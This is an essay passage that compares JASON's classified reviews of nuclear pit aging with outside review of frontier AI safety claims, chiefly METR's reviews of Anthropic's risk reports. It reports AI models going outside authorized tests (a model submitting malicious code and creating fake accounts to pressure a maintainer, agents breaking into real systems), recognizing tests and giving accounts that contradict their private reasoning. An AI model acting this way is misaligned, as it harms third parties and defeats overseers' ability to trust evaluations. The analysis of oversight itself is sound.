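Critics of the factories mostly accept JASON's findings but doubt that aging is the real reason for the program. In a 2025 report, Spaulding argued that new warheads were driving the demand. In its foreword, the physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel wrote that NNSA planned to make 800 W87-1 warheads for 400 land-based missiles. Those missiles already had enough modern warheads to carry one each. Garwin and von Hippel explained the larger number as a way to keep the option of putting three on each missile, as the United States did during the Cold War.

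Garwin had served on JASON's 1995 panel and contributed to its QMU review, so at least one prominent critic had seen classified evidence about warheads. He could give the public his opinion but not the evidence behind it.

The link between pit production and new warheads is public. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) lists the requirement for 80 pits a year alongside the W87-1 and another planned warhead, the W93. The lawmakers who wrote to the Energy Secretary in December 2025 doubted that even these two programs needed so many pits. They cited a former acting head of NNSA who had said that existing warheads could go on the next land-based missile, and they asked for a pause at Savannah River.

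Nuclear Watch claims that none of the planned pit production is to maintain the existing stockpile, while NNSA says new pits will replace aging ones. Both could be describing the same pits, since a warhead of new design that replaces an old warhead also replaces its pit. But aging cannot explain making pits for warheads that would add to the number each missile carries.

Critics have also overstated JASON's findings. In their October 2026 article, Spaulding and Asplund wrote that the latest study did not support a requirement for 80 pits a year, "much less 205." This is true, but the public summary contains no argument against those numbers either. Nuclear Watch wrote that the study showed "little, if any, change since 2006," although JASON had reported signs of aging that appeared only after 2010. SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) treats the old estimate of more than 100 years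 as still valid, noting that the new summary does not question it. But the summary gives no lifetime at all, so the lack of a challenge is weak evidence. SRS Watch also wrongly calls JASON the "research arm of NNSA," which makes the finding sound like an admission by the agency.

Anyone with the public documents can catch these mistakes, but checking NNSA is much harder when it relies on the full report or on classified requirements. Fretwell (2026) reports in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* that the agency interprets the 2026 study differently from the environmental groups. NNSA may have good reasons, but outsiders have only two pages to judge them by.

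### Why the argument continues

The dispute over pits is a favorable case for secret review because both sides cite the same reviewers. Nuclear Watch New Mexico says it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman for the legislation that led to the 2006 review, because hundreds of billions of dollars could depend on the laboratories' results. It wanted reviewers with clearances to check work it couldn't see, and it has relied on their answer ever since.

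JASON's reviews have narrowed the argument. The main disagreement is now about how long today's pits will last, how large a factory to build and what warheads to put the new pits in, rather than whether today's pits work. JASON can help with the question of pit lifetime, but nobody asked it to decide the other two.

After the 2006 review, the Federation of American Scientists said the finding should make a "huge difference" to the government's plans but probably would not, because officials' real aim was to keep a permanent production base. The prediction was too pessimistic about the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress stopped funding partly because old pits looked durable. It has been more accurate about factories, since the government went on to require 80 pits a year without publicly showing that JASON's estimate was wrong.

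Even a trusted review is less useful when the agency under review controls what people can read. Garwin and von Hippel complained that NNSA had not published an updated overview of pit aging, "leaving the field open for worst-case analyses." Without an update, opponents can also keep citing a figure from 2006. New estimates for each weapon are due by 2030, and if NNSA decides to publish a summary as detailed as the one from 2007, it would let both sides argue from current evidence.

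## Who checks the safety claims of frontier AI developers now

AI developers mostly judge the safety of their own models, then publish reports explaining why they consider the risk acceptably low. No frontier model undergoes anything like the yearly assessment of warheads. But outside review has grown since 2025, and much of the public record of it comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has reviewed several safety claims by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Government bodies in Britain and the United States also test models, and in September 2026 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors or evaluators.

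METR relies on donations. As of 2025, it said it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they had given it computing credits and free access to models. The agencies that order JASON's studies, by contrast, pay for them.

### The claim Anthropic made

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low," up from "very low" in its previous report.

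Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight numbered claims. The main ones are roughly as follows. The models probably have no strong abilities that they are hiding, and the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It is very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in all its behavior without anyone noticing. A model might still misbehave severely in particular circumstances, but the expected harm is low, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

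An argument with several layers is stronger than any one of them, but only if the layers do not fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that severe misalignment has escaped Anthropic's tests, and a 1 in 10 chance that the safeguards would then fail. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100. But a model that can detect tests may also be good at avoiding monitors. If the safeguards would fail half the time against such a model, the chance of both rises to 1 in 20.

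Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem when it listed, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes. It also thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in all its behavior. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent judge of its own trustworthiness.

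### What METR accepted and what it doubted

On October 20, METR published a review of this argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

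METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but that is little evidence that its successor will be safe. JASON could tell the government that most primaries would last a century, whereas METR's agreement covered models as they stood in July and was already three months old when METR published it.

Jurkovic and colleagues also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is more basic, because a reassuring result is only informative if the method could have produced a worrying one. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and the developer's method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 90 percent of high-risk cases, a "low" result reduces that chance to about 2 percent. If it detects only 30 percent,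 the chance falls only to about 15 percent. These figures are also invented, and nobody has published the real detection rate.

Anthropic had disclosed a failure of this kind in another part of the report. A classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons rather than misalignment, but it shows that operators can overestimate a safeguard for months.

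METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Some of these examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not show the examples to public readers, but it could warn them that the public version made the monitoring look too good.

METR stated the limits of its review at the top. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal report, so the reviewers were judging Anthropic's account of its evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check, though it improved some of its methodology and wording in response to comments. This was a good outcome, but it depended on Anthropic choosing not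 to use those rights.

### Right answers with weak arguments

METR has repeatedly accepted conclusions by Anthropic while criticizing the arguments for them. It first did so in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts for that review, so METR could judge whether the redactions were misleading.

Two of the later reviews concerned the risk that models might automate research and development, including AI development. METR (2026) published the first in May, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, before its release. The table compares these with the October review.

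| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR had to go on | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May (METR) | Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low | The February report and some non-public material | Correct, but the report did not establish it |
| June (METR) | Claude Mythos 5 | Its own tests and a little information from Anthropic | Probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks |
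| October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low | The internal version of the August report | Probably correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November (METR) | Anthropic's section on the risk from automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

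The May review best shows how outsiders can improve an argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model in their work. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." Its argument also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

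METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested the model could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. The lack of public reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

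Anthropic planned changes to the February report while METR was reviewing it, and METR published a separate review of each version. METR had done the same in March, when it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic made its corrections. JASON's public summaries do not provide this information about the weapons laboratories.

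In June, METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. The results were consistent with normal progress, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic suggested the same. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. As models become too capable for the tests outsiders can build, reviewers depend more on what the developer tells them.

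### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to what its employees have. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to doing this even if other companies did not.

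Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over the October review, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require some redactions.

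Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with several more organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, in addition to access.

Collecting evidence for METR led Anthropic to find a case it had missed, before the six arrived or METR had examined anything. The company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The search found three, but the agent overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and that it contained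 a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

The deeper access led to a much fuller investigation in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

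Anthropic has two interests in withholding information that would help competitors, because sharing it would cost the company money and might also speed up a race that many people consider dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell how much each interest contributed to a particular redaction. The law defines which nuclear information is secret, even if officials sometimes withhold more than they should, while the limits on disclosing an AI developer's evidence depend mostly on what the company and the evaluator agree.

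METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. A reader therefore knows what kind of evidence is missing but cannot check whether METR chose the right interpretation.

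One difference between the public and private versions of the August report became public. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, yet wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The public statement may well have been true, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain it was. Exposing such a gap requires someone who can read both versions and is free to discuss the difference.

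### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. Gyges considered METR too small for the job and too close to the people it reviews, and noted that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. People also move between Anthropic and METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described leaving Anthropic to join METR.

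Mello made a similar complaint about JASON in 1995, and it can be answered the same way. Few people understand frontier models well enough to review them, and most of them have worked with or for an AI developer. Benton can presumably recognize a weak argument from Anthropic's safety team faster than an accountant could, and was willing to write publicly that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Still, a reviewer who knows the people under review may readily correct their statistics but find it hard to suspect them of bad faith.

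METR's record does little to settle this. Its reviewers have bluntly criticized Anthropic's arguments, but in the 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports they agreed with the overall conclusion each time. Their agreement is consistent with the risk being low, but also with reviewers being reluctant to reach the most damaging conclusion.

Bank supervisors have legal powers, so a bank cannot remove them for being difficult, but Anthropic could decline to renew its agreement with METR. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial test, but evaluators who need a desk and a login at Anthropic to do their work depend on it operationally to some extent.

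METR has somewhat more leverage than this suggests, because it works with several developers and can speak in public. A company that ended METR's access would have to explain why to customers, rivals and possibly senators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might begin operating outside their developers' control. METR has also reviewed how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found gaps. On September 30 its president told a Senate subcommittee what METR had learned about incidents involving such agents (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

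### Evidence that other people can check

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was giving a personal view, thinks it is too soon to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of its aims because it learned in training to do well on such tests.

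Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods and see whether they work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help debate standards. The public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

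Cotra conceded that full openness was impossible. In August 2026, METR had published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code, partly because it had limited time and needed to protect trade secrets. Readers still had to trust that METR was not lying, but Cotra thought they did not have to trust its scientific judgment. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, redactions in the November assessment meant that readers had to rely on METR's judgment for most of the important evidence.

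Claims in cryptography, by contrast, can be stated and proved exactly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. At the end of November, the company published more sensitive results, with computer-checked proofs, on lattice problems, the mathematical basis of much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result was a method for solving some of these problems on a quantum computer far faster than cryptographers had thought possible.

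The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two US standards for encryption and digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. On December 3, the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

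The panel had an easier task than METR. It could check the mathematics without relying on Anthropic's word, and "does this break the standard?" is a much clearer question than "is this model's misalignment risk low?" Only the forecast depended mainly on judgment. Experts can estimate how quickly an attack will improve, or how quickly plutonium will age, but they cannot prove it.

### Government testers

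The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own tests and publishes findings that can embarrass a developer. In a 2026 test, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For example, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

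AISI reported the incident on August 4. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations together, so readers could compare the tester's account with the developer's. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. This is worse than a model being confused about whether it was in a simulation.

AISI was also partly responsible for the incident. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice in such tests, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. AISI has since changed that practice. Testing an AI agent requires running it, which can cause the harm the test is meant to measure, whereas JASON's members can study a warhead without any chance of setting it off.

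The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 for access to major new models before and after their release. The department renamed it in June 2025 and assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security.

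Checking an AI model for nuclear risks requires reviewers who know nuclear secrets, because an AI company's staff may not be able to tell whether an answer reveals something dangerous. NNSA began testing Claude in a classified setting in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones, with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. In this case NNSA, whose own claims JASON reviews, was the outside expert checking a private company's product. The public could see the accuracy figure but not the classified tests.

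### The White House accord and the law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed on September 29, 2026, is the broadest American commitment to outside review so far. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by a White House deadline of December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

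On this schedule, the companies must choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. Starting early helps because auditors need time to learn how a company works. But these auditors will at first have no common rules to apply, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. It is also unclear what the auditors will be entitled to see, whether they can interview staff without managers present, and who will receive their findings. The phrase "auditors or evaluators" could cover both a team of six people with employee-like access and a consulting firm that reads documents the company has selected.

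The laws passed by the end of 2025 also leave these questions open. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require an audit. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill requiring annual independent audits. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice under the AI Act calls for independent evaluators to test the models that pose the greatest risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or its developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

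Anthropic has said it wanted a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. It has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in fall 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the draft a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whom Mowshowitz discusses, objected that the draft would also make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but defended the company's overall record by listing safety measures that had cost it money.

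## Which parts of the JASON model fit frontier AI

JASON's way of working would be fairly easy to copy for frontier AI. Outside experts with a written charge could read a developer's private evidence and criticize its argument, much as METR already does. The lasting reassurance that JASON has sometimes offered would be harder to copy. JASON could judge in 2006 that most primaries would last a century because it was reviewing slow changes in a well-studied metal. AI models change much faster, and nobody has a comparable theory of how they fail.

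*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares the verification of nuclear treaties with that of possible AI treaties. Countries negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI are more speculative. Nuclear inspectors can also verify a treaty without learning most of the valuable research behind the weapons, and it is unclear whether AI inspectors could do the same. Exposure of secret research matters less in a review like JASON's, because its members have clearances and routinely see such research.

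### Many tests, little theory

Reviewers of AI can repeat a test as often as they like, which gives them one clear advantage over JASON. A tester can put 300 questions to a model in an afternoon, whereas the United States could never have fired 300 identical warheads to show that a type works 99 times in 100.

It is harder to know what the answers prove. Weapons scientists have physical theories about which conditions matter, so they can draw conclusions about some they have not tested. This is partly why JASON could discount swelling in old pits.

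AI researchers have much less information to work with. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives an example from image recognition. Researchers had altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked unchanged, yet a neural network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON wrote that a network's response to all possible inputs is "unknowable." A network's success on tested inputs is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond even to inputs that look almost the same.

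Rare failures also matter more in a product that people use constantly. The calculation that gave 300 straight successes for a failure rate below 1 in 100 gives about 3,000 for a rate below 1 in 1,000 conversations, with 95 percent confidence. A model that met that standard could still fail thousands of times a day if it held ten million conversations daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of the real ones, and developers cannot be sure of that.

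JASON's 2005 proposal to count how often nuclear tests had surprised the experts would transfer well to frontier AI, because a developer could write down a prediction before every test. But the frequency of surprises with old models is only a rough guide to the frequency with new ones.

### Reviews that take months

JASON's first review of pit lifetimes took about two years, but the slow pace did little harm because the pits hardly changed in that time. For its study of AI, JASON heard briefings in June and July 2016 and published its report in January 2017. A review that long today could last for most of the time between a developer's release of one model and the next.

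Outside reviewers can work faster than this. Anthropic gave METR one version of its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and another on March 3. METR reviewed both by the end of March. In its review of the February version, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak (METR 2026). By June METR was testing a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.

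JASON partly avoided the problem of time by reviewing methods, such as QMU, as well as particular weapons. Reviewers of frontier AI could likewise examine how a developer tests and monitors its models, since those practices usually outlast any one model. Reviewing methods is probably the best answer to the speed of AI development, but methods go out of date too. In 2019, 13 years after its review of pit lifetimes, JASON worried that the simulation codes might not be valid for old pits. In AI, the next release can raise the same doubt, as METR's tests of Mythos 5 showed.

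### Rivals as reviewers

Two laboratories design nuclear explosive packages for the weapons program, and the law requires each to provide people to critique the other's work. Frontier AI has more than two competing developers, and they understand one another's technology better than most outsiders do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information with the government and with one another, and that independent experts in universities and civil society receive the key parts. In a narrower exchange in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results.

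But Los Alamos and Livermore work for the same government, and neither can take the other's customers. An AI developer that fully explains why its model is safe may also reveal how to build a better one. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting most of METR's best evidence in November. A rival reviewing the model would also have a commercial motive to exaggerate faults, or to overlook them in the hope of similar treatment.

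A neutral group that examines several companies, as METR did in its pilot study, can compare their methods without passing one company's secrets to another. It cannot fully replace critics at a rival company, who know from their own work where a safety argument is likely to be weak.

### Owners, sponsors and experts

NNSA pays the weapons laboratories, so when it orders a JASON study it can tell them to brief the reviewers. No American agency has the same leverage over frontier AI developers. Private companies own the models and most of the evidence, and they largely decide who sees it.

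Private ownership of AI models has one advantage for reviewers. NNSA commissions reviews of its own program, whereas a government that commissioned reviews of private models would be checking someone else's work. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's most consequential outputs entirely on "institutional faith."

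The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed that federally funded research centers, including one that MITRE runs, help agencies test frontier models. The centers' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so the centers do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The federal government would still make the final decision.

However, a government sponsor can have its own interests, since it buys AI and wants American companies to stay ahead. The Commerce Department's testing center, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, is a worrying example. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, nominally an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the center as tiny and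 without a permanent leader. JASON is harder for one office to control because its members choose their own colleagues and serve several agencies, though the Pentagon nearly ended its work in 2019 by letting a contract expire.

Finding experts without financial ties is probably harder in AI than in physics. Most JASON members can live on university salaries, even if their institutions receive money from the Energy Department. In 2017 JASON observed that the most advanced AI research was increasingly possible only for large organizations with huge data sets and computing power. Professors who stay independent of those organizations see less of what goes on inside them.

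Not every reviewer needs to have built a frontier model. METR's criticism of the survey behind one of Anthropic's claims depended more on statistics than on inside knowledge. A group of statisticians, security specialists and former developers could check much of a safety argument, but some of them would need to have worked on such models recently. Those reviewers are the most likely to have ties to AI companies.

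### Models that recognize tests

An AI model might change its behavior because someone is examining it, so a reviewer has to ask whether the evidence would look different if the model had not recognized the test. JASON never has to ask this about a plutonium pit, because examination does not change how plutonium behaves.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell tests from real use, using 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score was roughly the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 percent. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. But the strongest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and government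 testers had moved on to Mythos 5 before the study appeared in September.

These scores measure an ability and do not show that models act on it. Li and colleagues asked the models directly and did not examine whether a model thinks about tests unprompted or behaves differently when it does. The scores also depend on the questions used, because questions that brought out the ability in one model could make another appear to be guessing.

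Testers cannot count on a model's answers to show whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that partly separated tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal pattern barely helped predict which answers would give one.

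The six models were much smaller than frontier ones, but Anthropic reported something similar about Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company wrote that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but expected future models to get better at it.

Evaluators already treat test recognition as a reason for doubt. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute calls test recognition an important limitation of its work. In March, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic study it more deeply.

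A model's ability to recognize tests can greatly weaken a safety claim. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 of every 100 real situations of a certain kind, and testers run 300 trials. If it never recognizes a test, the chance that they see no misbehavior is about 5 percent. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance rises to about 55 percent. Testers who knew the recognition rate could compensate by running 1,500 trials, but no number of trials would be enough if the model recognized every test.

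A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. Reviewers therefore cannot correct for recognition by always assuming that a model is worse than its test results.

A model can also give a misleading account of its own work. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute examined models that continued sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview's output to users did not match its private reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models. The institute was uncertain why.

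More realistic tests would be harder to recognize, but they can affect real people, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise with internet access. Most of the unauthorized actions came from Mythos 5, but two involved an OpenAI model.

As a partial remedy, AI reviewers could examine records of how models behave in real use as well as tests, much as the weapons program inspects warheads taken at random from the stockpile. Such records raise questions about users' privacy, though, and cannot show what a model would do in situations that have not yet arisen.

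### Margins in AI safety claims

QMU depends on knowing where failure begins. The closest thing to a point of failure in AI is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take extra precautions. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published frontier safety policies. The policies METR first studied, in 2024, all set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons or automating AI research, and committed the companies to test whether their models were approaching those thresholds.

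A warhead's threshold is physical, but a capability threshold is mostly a description in a policy. A model that crosses it may do no harm if its safeguards hold. There is also no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that work on AI safety has not answered "How safe is safe enough?" It says promoters of AI have instead relied on arms-race logic, which favors rapid adoption over strict standards.

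No developer appears to have published a ratio of margin to uncertainty for a safety claim. The figures on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research come fairly close to providing the numbers needed to calculate one. METR's figure of 1.97 was 0.03 short of a doubling, and Anthropic had not ruled out that the true factor was above 2, so in the weapons laboratories' terms, the uncertainty was larger than the margin.

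JASON's definition of a pit's lifetime, the age at which uncertainty equals margin, could be more useful than the ratio of margin to uncertainty. For example, a model might score 30 points below a threshold, with a possible error of 10 points. If each new release gains 5 points, margin will equal uncertainty after four releases, or one year if a release comes every three months. A developer could use this estimate to schedule its next outside review. The margin shrinks because the product improves, so the product may become more dangerous as it becomes more commercially successful.

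For now, developers would struggle to defend the numbers. METR found no upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities, so it could not say how far it might have underestimated them. Even the weapons laboratories, with much better theory, had trouble estimating their errors. *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (2013) repeats the National Research Council's warnings that scientists model some physical effects "crudely or not at all" and that separate uncertainties are difficult to combine into one. An AI developer that published a ratio today would probably give a false impression of precision, but it could still state the threshold, its estimate and the possible error separately.

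### What JASON expected of AI in 2017

In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON to explain recent advances in AI and say whether they were leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can. Seventeen people briefed the group over three days, and only one of them, Peter Norvig of Google, worked for a company. The study was unclassified and available to the public in full.

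JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI. It wrote that most computer scientists considered claims of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed." Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes an analyst, Andrew Owen Martin, who went further and said that AGI was "not even possible."

In his 2025 Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND asked what the government would do if an AI company announced, in the next few years, a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers.

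| What JASON wrote in 2017 | What followed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI was advancing in a "domain specific manner" | General-purpose models did software work and found new attacks on cryptographic schemes |
| The Pentagon should spend only modestly on AGI research | RAND's Mitre had presented AGI to the Senate as a source of hard security problems |
| Only large organizations could do more and more of the leading research | A few companies trained the frontier models |
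| Methods for verifying that AI systems do what people want were "immature" | METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |

JASON misjudged the pace of general-purpose AI but was right about reliability. Part of the mistake may be due to the Pentagon's question, which was mostly whether the necessary breakthroughs had already happened. No was a reasonable answer in 2016. But advice about how much to spend on AGI also required a forecast, and JASON cited a panel of AI researchers who thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. Physicists can estimate pit lifetimes partly from measured decay rates, but there was no such rate for progress in AI.

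The more durable part of the study was about engineering. JASON thought AI was in the early part of commercial production, the stage between craft and professional engineering. It advised the Pentagon to help develop a discipline of AI engineering and to test systems outside the range of expected behavior.

In covering the study, the Federation of American Scientists (2017) stressed how hard it is to establish that AI systems are safe and reliable, while Motherboard reported in its headline that AI would not threaten humanity. JASON had not promised that, but a confident remark about the distant future attracted more attention than the warning about reliability.

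### How much of a review should be secret

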